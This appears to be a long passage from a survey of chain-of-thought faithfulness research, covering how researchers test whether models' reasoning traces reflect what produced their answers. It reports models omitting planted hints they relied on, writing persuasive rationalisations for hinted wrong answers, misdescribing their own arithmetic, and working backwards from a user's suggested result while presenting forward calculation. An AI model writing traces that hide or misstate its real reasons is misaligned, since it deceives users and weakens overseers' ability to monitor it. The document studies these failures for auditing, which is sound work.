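Suppose the 21st mark and every later one move two places to the right. The first twenty stay at positions 3 to 136, the 21st moves from 143 to 145, and the 50th moves from 346 to 348. A model that reads the whole row should answer 348, while one that extrapolates from the first few marks should answer 346.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the general reason for such tests. If we say a child has learned a general algorithm, we expect the child to succeed on new versions of the task. If the child fails, the original test did not measure what we thought it did.

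An answer of 346 would be strong evidence that the network does not reliably follow the marks to the 50th. If an extrapolating network gives 346 on 90 percent of shifted rows, and a network that reads the whole row gives it by mistake on 5 percent, the likelihood ratio is 18 in favor of extrapolation. Both networks would have written the same trace for the original row. But 346 would not show that the network multiplied, because it could also have extrapolated an answer before it wrote anything.

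The model might also have tried to read the whole row and failed. To check this, the researcher needs rows with irregular marks, where no rule gives the answer. If the model can't find the 50th mark there either, an answer of 346 on the shifted row is weak evidence about its choice of strategy. Most models would probably fail on a row of bare symbols, given how few identical items they could count in Dai and Fan's test. Printing a number beside each position should help. Three models with counting capacities of 89, 115 and 352 made no mistakes looking up entries in tables of up to 1,000 word-number pairs, where every entry had its own name.

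An answer of 348 would show that the later marks affected the result, but not whether the network followed the marks one by one, noticed the single wide gap and added 2 to the formula, or settled on 348 before writing. If the trace still contains only the rule "every 7 places" but ends in 348, the answer does not follow from that rule, so something else must have supplied it.

A model may also miss a change because transformers are insensitive to small changes in a long prompt. Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, proved this for a class that includes most modern language models. For any such network and any tolerance, changing a small enough fraction of the prompt moves the next-token probabilities by no more than that tolerance, provided the last token stays the same. They also gave several models a row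 of 190 zeros and changed one symbol at random, a hundred times over, and the predicted next token never changed.

The shifted row differs from the original in 63 of 360 symbols (about 17 percent), which may be enough for a model to detect. Moving only the 50th mark would change two symbols, and the answer might then stay at 346 for reasons unrelated to strategy. The theorem does not give the size of the fraction for a given model. It also does not cover traces that grow longer with the prompt, so for reasoning models it is only a reason for caution.

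Researchers have tested real models with altered inputs like these. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) examined how models that accept images count objects. When the models tagged objects as they counted, they did better on regular grids than on scattered objects (90 versus 79 percent for one model, Flash-Lite), as expected if they multiplied rows by columns. Rotating a grid by 20 to 40 degrees keeps the number of rows and columns the same, but all the models had difficulty with rotated grids. The paper concludes from this and a second control that the models did not multiply, and that regular grids had helped because they were easier to scan in order. The rotation alone would be weaker evidence, because it might also make the rows harder to see.

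In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2 model to solve chains of additions and subtractions without writing any steps. When the training problems always listed the premises in the order of calculation, the model learned to compute one intermediate result after another inside the network, and it was 99 percent accurate on problems one step longer than any in training. When the premises came in random order, the model learned a shortcut, which was to chain the numbers together without working out the variables. The shortcut gives the right result for additions, where order makes no difference, but fails on a premise such as b = 3 − a, where the model has to subtract a variable. A test that contained only additions would not have distinguished the shortcut from step-by-step calculation.

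One run of such a test proves little. Dai and Fan repeated their counting test five times on ten models, and a model's replies at a given length matched about as often as independent draws would. The researcher should therefore use many rows, with different starting points, spacings and shifts.

### Changing the written stride

The other test edits the trace and keeps the row unchanged. The researcher replaces "every 7 places" with "every 8 places", deletes everything after it, and lets the model continue. A model that uses the written number should reach 3 + 49 × 8 = 395.

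An answer of 395 would show that the written number can determine the result, but not how the network found the 7 or how it carries out the multiplication. It also would not establish that the unedited answer depended on the written number, because the network might have had 346 available internally in both runs and followed the text only when the two conflicted.

If the model still answers 346, it either did not use the edited number or corrected it, as in the earlier sum. What it writes next can help show which. If it writes that the spacing is really 7, it has compared the edited sentence with the row. If it writes "3 + 49 × 8 = 346", the false equation suggests that the answer did not come from the sum. Neither continuation shows whether the network looked back along the row, multiplied by a 7 it held internally, or settled the answer at the start.

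It also matters where the researcher makes the edit. If the researcher also rewrites the formula as 3 + 49 × 8, an answer of 395 shows only that the model can do the arithmetic. The row in this example gives the model another clue that 395 is wrong, because it ends at position 360. Lengthening the row to 400 would remove that clue, but position 395 would then hold the 57th mark. Researchers have made similar edits to real traces, and the results differ between models and tasks.

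Together, the two tests give these predictions for a model that makes no slips and does not correct the edited text.

| How the network gets the answer | Later marks shifted by 2 | Written stride changed to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the spacing from early marks and multiplies the written number | 346 | 395 |
| Finds the spacing from early marks and multiplies without the written number | 346 | 346 |
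| Follows the marks along the row to the 50th | 348 | 346 |
| Settles the answer first, from early marks | 346 | 346 |
| Settles the answer first, from the whole row | 348 | 346 |

Only the first mechanism predicts a pair of outcomes that no other mechanism predicts. The other four fall into two groups of two, and the mechanisms in each group make identical predictions, so the likelihood ratio between them is still 1. The researcher has to look inside the network to tell the mechanisms in each group apart.

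### What a stride looks like inside a network

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, found a network that does use regular distances. They trained transformers on the output of a common type of random number generator, which computes each number from the one before:

$$x_{t+1} = (a x_t + c) \bmod m$$

With a = 5, c = 3, m = 8 and a starting value of 1, the sequence is 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, and then it repeats. In binary this is 001, 000, 011, 010, 101, 100, 111, 110. The last digit repeats every two numbers, the middle digit every four, and the first digit every eight. The last two digits of the next number can therefore be copied from the number four places before it, which leaves only the first digit to work out.

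Tao and colleagues studied a model with one layer and a single attention head, trained with m = 2,048. To predict each number, the head gave the most weight to the position $2^k$ places before it, where $2^k$ was the largest power of two that the context allowed, and the next most to the position half as far back. Accuracy rose in steps at context lengths of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, as expected if each doubling let the model copy one more digit.

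They then hid every earlier number except the one with the most weight. The model could still copy the low digits but could no longer predict the high ones. Restoring the number with the second most weight improved the copying, but predictions of the high digits remained poor. The model evidently needed the weaker links to other positions to predict the high digits.

This is much better evidence than a sentence about spacing. Tao and colleagues found a component that attends a regular distance back, an explanation of why that distance helps, and an intervention that damages the part of the answer the explanation predicts. For the row of marks, the equivalent would be a head that attends seven places back from each X, or eight when the spacing in the prompt is eight, and whose removal stops the model from finding later marks. However, the networks in the study were small, processed only number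 sequences, and wrote no explanations. The results illustrate this kind of evidence but do not establish whether a large language model would solve the example in this way.

Finding the number 7 inside the network would not be enough. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) examined a transformer that extracts one digit of a number N in base B, using

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^{D}} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

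where D is the position of the digit. For the tens digit of 346, the obvious method is to divide by 10, drop the fraction to get 34, and take the remainder after division by 10, which is 4. The network did contain quantities resembling the intermediate quotient. But interventions showed that the output drew on earlier information about which digit the prompt had requested, and that the network combined its three inputs late, after carrying them mostly along separate paths. Someone who had found only the quotient would have credited it with the wrong algorithm.

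In other cases, the trace and the internal measurements agree. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) studied models that counted items scattered through a long prompt by listing them in the trace. Just before the model wrote each item, its attention focused on that item in the prompt. We would expect this if the list reflects how the model found the items, but the analysis covers only traces with a list that the researchers could parse.

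### Two algorithms behind the same answers

The clearest case of two mechanisms for one task comes from Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. They trained models to read a sequence of up to 100 reshufflings of three or five objects and output the arrangement after each one. Because the output looks like a running record, a reader would naturally conclude that the model updates the arrangement one step at a time.

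Li and colleagues found no evidence that any of the models did this. Some instead combined neighbouring reshufflings in blocks. After one layer, each position held the combined effect of the last two reshufflings. That number doubled with each further layer, so about seven layers are enough for a hundred reshufflings. Other models first computed whether the reshufflings amounted to an even or odd number of swaps between two objects, which rules out half of the possible arrangements. They then combined reshufflings in blocks to choose among the rest.

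Probes and activation patching both separated the two groups, and they classified every model the same way. In the models that used the shortcut, a probe could read the even-or-odd result from fairly early layers, while in the others it could do so only at the last layer or not at all. Models that differed only in the order of their training data sometimes ended up in different groups.

Both groups answered perfectly on sequences up to about the length used in training, so their outputs differed only on longer sequences. There, models with the shortcut kept getting the even-or-odd part right after they had begun to get the arrangement wrong, while the others began to get both wrong at the same length. An auditor who sees only outputs should therefore pay special attention to errors near the limit of a model's ability.

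Li and colleagues describe these patterns as necessary but not sufficient signs of each algorithm, so their absence rules the algorithm out, but a model that shows them may still be doing something more complicated. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against simple step-by-step updating than for any particular alternative.

### Inferring a mixture from mistakes

An earlier study, *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024), relied on models' mistakes alone. It asked GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 to decode shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The prompt showed the models how to decode one letter per line and then write out the word.

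The researchers predicted how accuracy would vary under different kinds of processing. A model that followed the rule exactly would score 100 percent at every shift. If each move along the alphabet carried some risk of error, accuracy would fall as the shift grew. Memorisation would raise accuracy at a shift of 13, which internet forums often use to hide spoilers. A model that favoured probable text would do better when the answer was a common word.

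GPT-4 showed signs of all three influences and did not follow the rule exactly. Its accuracy fell as the shift rose towards 12 and recovered towards 25, as if it sometimes moved one letter forward instead of 25 back. There was also a peak at a shift of 13, where it decoded 70 of 100 common words but only 26 of 100 nonsense strings.

In 55 of those 70 correct answers, the letters in the trace did not spell the word that GPT-4 then gave. For example, a trace may list S, T, A and Z and end with "STAY". An auditor would label all 70 traces as letter-by-letter decoding, but most of them would fail a derivability check. When Prabhakar and colleagues had the model write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter, performance fell to about its level without any written reasoning, so the letters did help.

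The researchers suggest that GPT-4 had two ways to reach the answer for a shift of 13: using the letters it had written out, or recalling the answer directly from the coded word. The error patterns fit this account, but the researchers did not examine the model's internal computation, and other mixtures might fit too. The percentages are out of date because all three models predate reasoning models. The method is still useful whenever competing mechanisms would produce different errors.

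### Running a trace as a program

If a trace describes a procedure, it should predict the model's answer to a slightly different question. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) turned this idea into an automatic test for traces of school-level word problems.

1. A parser extracts the equations from the trace. It replaces each number with its source, which may be a quantity in the question or the result of an earlier step, and keeps any other number as a constant. The result is a small program.
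2. The test changes one quantity in the question that the program uses.
3. The program runs with the new quantity and produces a predicted answer.
4. The model answers the changed question. A match supports the trace, and a mismatch counts against it.

In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, so the right answer is $18. The model's trace multiplied 16 by 3 to get 48, subtracted 3 and then 4 to get 41, and doubled that to get 82. Every equation in the trace is true, as in 67 percent of the model's wrong traces, so checking the arithmetic would not find the mistake. When the price rose to $5, the program predicted 205 but the model answered 450, so the trace failed the test.

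Hegde ran the test on LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, and found a suitable change for 937 of 1,319 questions. For 847 of these, the parser could also read an answer in the first trace.

| Result of the test | Correct traces | Wrong traces | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 146 | 95 | 60.6% |
| Not supported | 122 | 484 | 20.1% |
| All | 268 | 579 | 31.6% |

The test supported 54.5 percent of correct traces and 16.4 percent of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 3.32. Before the test, the odds that a trace was correct were 268 to 579, or 0.46. Support raised them to about 1.54, which corresponds to the 60.6 percent probability in the table. A mismatch was weaker evidence, favouring a wrong trace by a ratio of 1.84, because 45.5 percent of correct traces also produced one. The model answered only 28.6 percent of the changed questions correctly, so its answers often failed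 to match even a sound program. Hegde expects fewer false alarms from a stronger model but did not test one.

These ratios compare correct answers with wrong ones, not two mechanisms. Hegde treats the program as a hypothesis about the procedure the trace describes, "not as a claim about the ...". A model that makes the same mistake on both questions will also pass. Of the 180 traces that carried out a wrong plan correctly, 40 passed.

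In the row-of-marks example, some changes to the question test the written rule better than others. The program in that trace is 3 + (n − 1) × 7. If we ask for the 40th mark instead of the 50th, the program gives 276, but so does every other method that works on a regular row. The shifted row is a better test, because the program still gives 346 while the 50th mark is now at 348.

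## How often do visible explanations leave out or misstate what produced the answer?

To show that an explanation is wrong, an auditor needs independent evidence of what produced the answer. One way to get it is to trace the computation inside the network, but this is slow and often fails. The other is to change one thing in the prompt, confirm that the answer changes with it, and check whether the explanation mentions the change.

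### An addition that the model explained wrongly

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the computation behind the addition mentioned earlier. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

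Researchers found two parallel paths inside the network when it added 36 and 59. One estimated the size of the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives roughly 92. The other found the last digit by adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which gives a number ending in 5. Together, the results give 95. Nothing in the traced paths corresponds to carrying a 1.

A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so to trace the paths, the researchers trained a substitute for the network's feed-forward units. It is made of 30 million "features", most of which are inactive at any moment. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a number that ends in 9. For each prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly the active features affected one another and the output, removed the weak links, and grouped features with similar meanings.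 They call the resulting diagram an attribution graph.

The substitute only approximates the real network, so the graph is a hypothesis. The researchers test it by suppressing or swapping features in the real network. For example, the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers swapped in the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

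The model's explanation was partly right, since the network did combine the 6 and the 9. Lindsey and colleagues think the rest was wrong because the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It developed the parallel paths by training to predict text, and its explanation imitates how people describe addition.

The model gave this explanation when asked, so it isn't a raw reasoning trace. The model had answered in one word without writing out the columns, and it might have used them if it had written them. The case also doesn't establish how often explanations misstate what produced the answer. The researchers say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes.

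The claim to have carried the 1 is false, because that step apparently did not take place. Explanations can also omit something that influenced the answer, or rationalise by giving reasons, which may all be true, for an answer the network had reached by other means. Most published percentages measure omission, the easiest of these faults to detect from outside the network.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the usual test for omission in 2023. They built sets of similar prompts that differed in one biasing feature. This feature changed the models' answers but did not appear in their reasoning, as the blogger nostalgebraist recounts in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024). Later studies mostly follow these steps:

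1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B, or invented metadata that lists B as the answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of their traces mention the hint.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test on two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Their paper, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. For a group of more troubling hints, including one stating that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41 percent for Claude and 19 percent for R1. The traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those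 that mentioned it, so a preference for short answers does not explain the omissions.

Models sometimes change their answers when someone simply asks again, and omitting a hint that had no effect doesn't make a trace inaccurate. Chen and colleagues therefore used switches to the other options to estimate how many switches to the hinted option were random. Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions, first without a hint and then with one. It switches to the hinted option 200 times and to one of the two remaining options 60 times. If random switches fall evenly across the options, about 30 of the 200 were random. If 50 traces mention the hint, the adjusted rate of mention is 50 out of 170, or 29 percent, instead of 50 out of 200, or 25 percent.

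However, random switches may not be spread evenly across the answer options. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, notes that a model that got a question wrong may get it right on a second attempt without using the hint. If the hint gave the correct answer, the test would count this switch as an influence of the hint that the trace left out.

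Chen and colleagues also tried to raise the rate through training. They rewarded Claude for correct answers to difficult mathematics and coding problems, on the theory that this would make it rely more on its written reasoning. The rate rose at first but levelled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on another.

In another experiment, Anthropic researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched hints in the prompt. The models learned to do so in more than 99 percent of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2 percent of the time. In many of the traces, they instead argued that the wrong answer was right. In Anthropic's illustration, a model is asked what raises the risk of cancer, is given a hint that the answer is fish, and writes a long argument for that answer.

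The experiment shows that the hint helped cause the answer and that the trace left this cause out. It doesn't show whether the network copied the hinted letter directly or whether the hint made arguments for that option seem stronger as the model wrote them. Anthropic concludes that reasoning models "very often hide their true thought processes", but the word "hide" goes further than the evidence. The reward depended on the chosen option, so it favored neither mentioning the hint nor concealing it.

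### Newer models and stricter judges

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, some released in late 2025 or early 2026. The study used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer in a written hint. The share of these cases in which the trace acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

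Model size did not predict how often traces acknowledged the hint. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56 and 81 percent. The kind of hint made a large difference. Traces acknowledged an answer key obtained without authorisation 79 percent of the time, a professor's opinion 54 percent, and a claim that the model had previously chosen the option 36 percent.

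Young did not adjust for random switching, but the data allow a rough adjustment. Moving the target answer to the first position, without adding any text, produced 186 switches. The claim about a previous choice produced 650. If 186 of those were also random, and none of their traces mentioned the hint, the rate for that hint would rise from 36 to 50 percent. The same adjustment would raise the rate for the unauthorised answer key only from 79 to 84 percent, so random switching most affects the rates for hints that produce few switches.

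DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost twice the 39 percent in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, an updated version of the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may all have contributed to the difference.

The measured rate depends heavily on how faithfulness is defined. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 traces in three ways. A search for telltale phrases gave 74.4 percent. When a panel of three language models also judged the traces that the search had missed, the rate rose to 82.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged every trace, gave 69.7 percent. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the search and panel combined, but seventh by Sonnet's judgements.

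The combined method and Sonnet disagreed most on traces involving the professor's opinion. The combined method counted 97 percent of these traces as faithful and Sonnet counted 54 percent, with a kappa of only 0.06. In 883 traces the combined method found an acknowledgement and Sonnet did not, while the reverse happened in two. The phrase search counts any mention of the professor, but Sonnet's task was to classify whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. A trace that mentions the professor's preference for B and then gives biological reasons for B would pass the search but could fail Sonnet's test.

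Traces from these models rarely omit this hint. More often, they include it but give other reasons for the answer. A reader would still know that the prompt contained the professor's opinion, and could test its effect by removing it.

A keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the traces but only 28.6 percent of the final answers that followed them. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but the answers may omit the hint because they are short and leave out most of what the traces contain. Either way, an auditor who can obtain only worked solutions or summaries should not use these rates.

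### Is an omission unfaithful?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that written reasoning can mislead and is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy interpretation of a model. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint experiments do not distinguish unfaithfulness from incompleteness. A transformer's computation is spread over many components, so any account of it in a few sentences has to leave things out. A trace may therefore omit the hint and still be accurate about the factors it includes.

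One study first reproduced the usual result. It gave three small models hints in the form of a professor's opinion, metadata, or black squares that marked an option. In every setting, when models switched their answers after seeing a hint, at least 80 percent of their traces did not mention it. The study then applied other measures to those traces.

One measure replaces the whole trace with three dots and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes. More than 20 percent of the traces counted as faithful in many settings, and 60 percent did for one model with the black squares. Another measure alters the model's weights to make it "unlearn" a single step of the trace, then checks whether its answer without a trace changes. At least half of the eligible traces from Llama-3.2-3B passed this test. The two measures often ranked the models differently.

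These results show that some traces that leave out a cause of the answer still contain text, or express knowledge, that affects the answer, so they don't conflict with the hint counts. The disagreement is about which of these properties should be called "faithfulness".

Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether the models could mention the hint if they had more opportunities. They generated 128 responses to each prompt and kept the $n$ responses that switched to the hinted answer. If $c$ of those mention the hint, the chance of finding at least one mention among $k$ of them is

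$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With the professor's opinion, this figure came close to 90 percent for gemma-3-4b at $k = 16$ but stayed below 50 percent for the other two small models. It hardly rose for the metadata and the black squares. Zaman and Srivastava infer that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, and that occasional, random faithfulness would not produce a steady rise.

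That inference is weak, because the formula's value never falls as $k$ grows and rises whenever some traces mention the hint. If 13 traces in 100 do, a person who reads one has a 13 percent chance of learning about the hint, and a person who reads 16 of them has a 91 percent chance. The rise would look the same whether the other 87 traces had omitted the hint for brevity or had nothing to do with it. The experiment also varied the number of traces, not their length, so it can't show that tight limits on length cause omissions. It does give auditors a reason to sample many traces for the same question.

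Their strongest evidence comes from combining prompts and traces. Let $x$ be the plain question and $x_h$ the question with the hint. Let $c$ be the trace the model wrote without the hint, and $c_h$ a trace it wrote with the hint but without mentioning it. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the direct effect of the hint and its effect through the text are

$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}[\,p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\,]$$

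$$\text{through the text} = \mathbb{E}[\,p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\,]$$

Suppose a model gives the hinted answer with 10 percent probability when it sees the plain question and the trace it wrote for that question. Adding the hint to the question while keeping that trace raises the probability to 40 percent, so the hint's direct effect is 30 percentage points. Keeping the plain question but swapping in the trace the model wrote with the hint raises the probability from 10 to 60 percent, so the hint's effect through the text is 50 points.

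The professor's opinion had an effect through the text that was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three question sets. Metadata influenced the answer mostly directly, while the black squares influenced it mostly through the text. The pattern was less consistent in larger models. With metadata, Qwen-3-32B's text made the hinted answer less likely.

This is good evidence that many traces influence the answer, but it does not show that they give the real reasons for it. If a model chose B because of the hint and then wrote a persuasive case for B, pasting that case under the question without the hint would also make B more likely, because a rationalisation can influence any later reader, including the model that wrote it.

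Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the language model they used to detect mentions of the hint performed poorly, with 36 percent precision and 31 percent recall. Their findings held when they repeated the first two measures on traces that contained none of the hint's words. They claim only that a missing hint does not prove a trace unfaithful, and they are right. An auditor can still conclude that such a trace leaves out a cause of the answer and so is not a full account of the mechanism.

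### Hints that take work to use

A model can process a clue like "the answer is B" in one forward pass, so it doesn't need to write about it. METR therefore asked whether models still leave out the clue when they have to solve a problem to use it. Its researchers wrote 131 clues, ranging from puzzles to plain statements of the answer. One was an email that gave the answer as 4 more than the solution to a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta.

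They also replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers, which made lucky guesses very unlikely. They kept only the problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts without a clue. To measure how much a model needed written reasoning to solve a clue, they asked each model to solve it without any. If the model was right no more than 1 percent of the time, they classified the clue as needing a trace.

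METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B. Among 21,272 responses to clues that the models needed a reasoning trace to use, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed how it had worked the clue out. The three clues METR copied from Anthropic's earlier tests were all easy enough to use without a trace. Anthropic had noted that its questions might not be hard enough to require one.

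METR's figure depends on a more lenient definition of faithfulness. A trace passes if it either acknowledges the clue or contains every major step of the reasoning. In METR's example, the clue gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2. A trace passes even if it attributes the multiplication to a dream, as long as it works through 16 and then 23. Such a trace misstates where the expression came from, but a reader can see the calculation. When METR required an explicit mention of the clue, the models often failed even on complex clues.

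Claude 3.7 Sonnet also ignored many of the clues more than 85 percent of the time, so the researchers added an unusual prompt that made the models use them more often. This prompt may also have made the traces more open. The result still matters for audits because it suggests that omissions are concentrated in steps the network can complete without writing them out. METR also found that a language model reading only the problem and the response could usually detect when a clue had been used, even if the trace did not acknowledge it.

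### Contradictory answers without a hint

Users seldom plant hints, so in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for misleading explanations in answers to ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions that compare the same two things in opposite orders, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. One answer in each pair should be yes and the other no. They put each question ten times to 15 deployed models and one model without instruction training.

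Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It placed the two in different hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In the trace for one of those incorrect answers, it argued that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents. Each argument looks reasonable alone, but if the model had applied the first one consistently, it would have answered yes to the second question.

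Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to all questions of that type had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points. Finally, the model had to be less accurate on the question whose correct answer went against that leaning. These conditions exclude most isolated mistakes.

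| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 0.04% |

These percentages are not comparable with the hint results. In Anthropic's study, DeepSeek R1 omitted the hint in 61 percent of the cases where a hint had changed its answer. The 0.37 percent is a share of all the question pairs, most of which gave the model no particular reason to go wrong.

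The lowest rates are too small to interpret closely. Claude's 0.04 percent is two pairs, and R1's 0.37 percent is 18. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2 percent of their questions are still ambiguous, which could account for all of these pairs. With a larger thinking budget, Claude answered more questions instead of declining, sometimes with invented facts, and its rate rose slightly.

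The results for the weaker models are harder to dismiss, but they don't establish rationalisation. Changing the order of a question may change which facts the model recalls. The model could then reach contradictory answers by reasoning from different facts, without rationalising. Across eight models, a median of 52 percent of the unfaithful pairs used different facts but the same style of argument, which fits this explanation.

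However, in a median of 18 percent, the model used the same facts but changed the argument, so differences in recall can't explain those cases. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that probes on activations from before the reasoning began could partly predict whether the model leaned towards yes or no. This supports the view that the model sometimes began forming its answer before it wrote the argument, though a predictable leaning need not be what decides a particular answer. They say their measure tests behavioural faithfulness, and that passing it is necessary but not sufficient for the text to match the internal computation.

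They also found false statements in mathematical proofs. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers $n$ the equation $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, correctly answered that only $n = 1$ works. To rule out all larger values, it tried one set of numbers for $n = 2$, then cited a "careful examination of the constraints" that appears nowhere in its response. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step invalid. The written argument can't have established the answer, so the network may have guessed it, remembered it, or found partial support for it internally.

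Researchers have to look inside a model to show that it worked backwards from an answer. Lindsey and colleagues did this when Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. The user said in the prompt that they had worked out the result by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and then multiplied it by 5, as if it had calculated forwards. The attribution graph showed that the network had divided the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the response away from 0.8.

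When the researchers changed the user's suggested result, the model's working changed to reach the new one. When they replaced the cosine with the square root of 64, which the model could calculate, it wrote 8 whatever result the user suggested. Their method does not trace how attention selects information, so it could not show why the model had used the user's number.

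## Does the model use the text it writes?

A trace can misstate the reasons for an answer and still help produce it. To test whether a trace affects the answer, researchers change the trace and check whether the answer changes. Most of this work builds on *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), in which Lanham and colleagues cut traces short, paraphrased them and inserted errors. They found that cutting or corrupting a trace can lower accuracy, so at least some of the text helps produce the answer.

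The researcher puts the altered trace where the model's own reasoning would stand and has the model continue. Usually the researcher forces an answer at once by adding the marker that ends the reasoning, but some studies let the model reason further first. If $x$ is the question, $z$ the original trace, $z'$ the altered one and $y$ the model's original answer, the effect of the change is

$$P(y \mid x, z) - P(y \mid x, z')$$

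Studies that record only right and wrong answers report the drop in accuracy instead.

| Change to the trace | What the researcher measures | What an effect supports |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it off early | Accuracy, or the probability of the final answer, at each cut | The missing part supplied something the forced answer needed |
| Insert an error | Drop in accuracy, or how often the answer adopts the error | The answer depends on the altered words or numbers |
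| Paraphrase it | Accuracy with the same content in other words | The answer depends on wording as well as content |
| Shuffle its lines, words or tokens | How much of the trace's benefit survives | The answer depends on order |
| Swap in another question's trace | Drop in the probability of the original answer | The answer depends on what this trace contains, beyond its length and style |
| Resample from a chosen step | How often new continuations reach an answer, with and without the step | The step makes that answer more or less likely |

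Resampling takes many runs. Suppose a model is adding 7, 8 and 6, and 90 of 100 new continuations reach 21 when they start just after the written "15", compared with 70 of 100 when they start just before it. Writing "15" then raises the chance of 21 by 20 percentage points. Many of the continuations that start earlier will write "15" anyway, so a small difference would not mean that the model ignores the number.

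As in the edited-stride example, an unchanged answer is ambiguous in all of these tests, because the model may have repaired the damage.

### Cutting and swapping traces

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, had five open-weight models answer 198 difficult science questions and about 12,000 questions from a broader set, all multiple-choice. They cut each trace at every tenth of its length, gave the model the part before each cut, ended the reasoning there and recorded the probability of each answer letter. On the science questions, accuracy rose from 31–42 percent with no trace to 49–73 percent with the whole trace.

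A longer prompt might help regardless of its content, so the test was repeated with other text of the same length. The ranges cover all five models and both sets of questions.

| Text given to the model | Change in accuracy compared with no trace (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Its own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Its own trace with the tokens shuffled | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| Another question's trace | −18.4 to +3.0 |
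| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |

Length and a reasoning style therefore explain little of the gain. Most of the gain comes from something specific to the question, but the test doesn't identify what. Accuracy rose fastest over the last 40 percent of the trace, where the model may have been completing a calculation or the text may have begun to state the answer. A forced answer also shows only what the model outputs at that point, but probes may find the answer in its activations earlier.

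Formatting can also distort these curves. The accuracy of one model, Qwen3-8B, fell when it received the last tenth of its trace. In 27 percent of its traces, the model had written a typesetting command that draws a box around an answer, and this biased the forced answer towards option A. A researcher who hadn't checked the traces might have concluded that further reasoning had led the model to abandon correct answers.

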